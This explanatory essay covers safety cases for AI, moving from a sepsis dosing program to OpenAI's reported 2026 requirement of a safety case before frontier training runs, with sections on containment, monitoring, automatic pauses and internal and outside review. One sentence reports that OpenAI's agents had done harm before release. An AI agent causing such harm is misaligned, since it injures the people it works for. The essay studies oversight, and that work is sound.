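Sometimes developers cannot safely collect the evidence they need. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Testing its advice directly would mean following it, which might harm patients. Its developers instead used records of what doctors had done to estimate how well its recommendations would have worked. But the program uses only the data in the electronic record, and a doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient already has too much fluid.

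Burton and colleagues want a safety case to state what the designer, the operator and the user are each responsible for. They propose that engineers, lawyers and others compare their judgements about particular situations with their general principles, and revise both until they fit together. This could settle whether an autonomous car should cross a solid line, but they acknowledge that it doesn't settle who is responsible for events after the design stage.

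### Safety cases before training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI models should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI adopted much of this position after the incidents of 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

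Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The safety case must cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers something that invalidates the case, such as a new security flaw. By 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

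Requiring the case before training makes sense, because OpenAI's agents had done harm before release. But it makes the case harder to write. The shuttle's developer can test the vehicle that will carry passengers, whereas nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained yet. The model's developer has to rely more on evidence about the containment and monitoring, and cannot be sure how either will perform against a more capable model.

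### Who checks the case

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to go ahead, and may look mainly for evidence that it can. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests. If the developer reports only the passes, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will have at least one to report. This can happen without anyone lying, because engineers may honestly believe that the failed tests were badly designed.

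David Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before resigning. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches does not establish that any particular report was wrong, but a hurried team has less time to look for evidence against its own conclusion.

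Independent review is the usual remedy. In OpenAI's internal version, an employee looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. This is better than having the people who wrote the case check it themselves, but the reviewers still work for the company that wants to train the model.

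An employee must also feel free to dissent. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Whatever the reason, an outside reviewer has less to fear from the developer's managers than an employee does. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

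Jaspreet Singh of Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The evaluators announced this on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models, but the report does not make clear when they found the flaws or when OpenAI fixed them.

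An outside reviewer can check only what the developer lets it see, and may hope for further contracts from that developer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. Shared standards could stop each company from choosing the claim easiest for it to support. But a body set up by the developers would need the power to publish findings they disliked, and someone would need the authority to halt a training run when its safety case failed.
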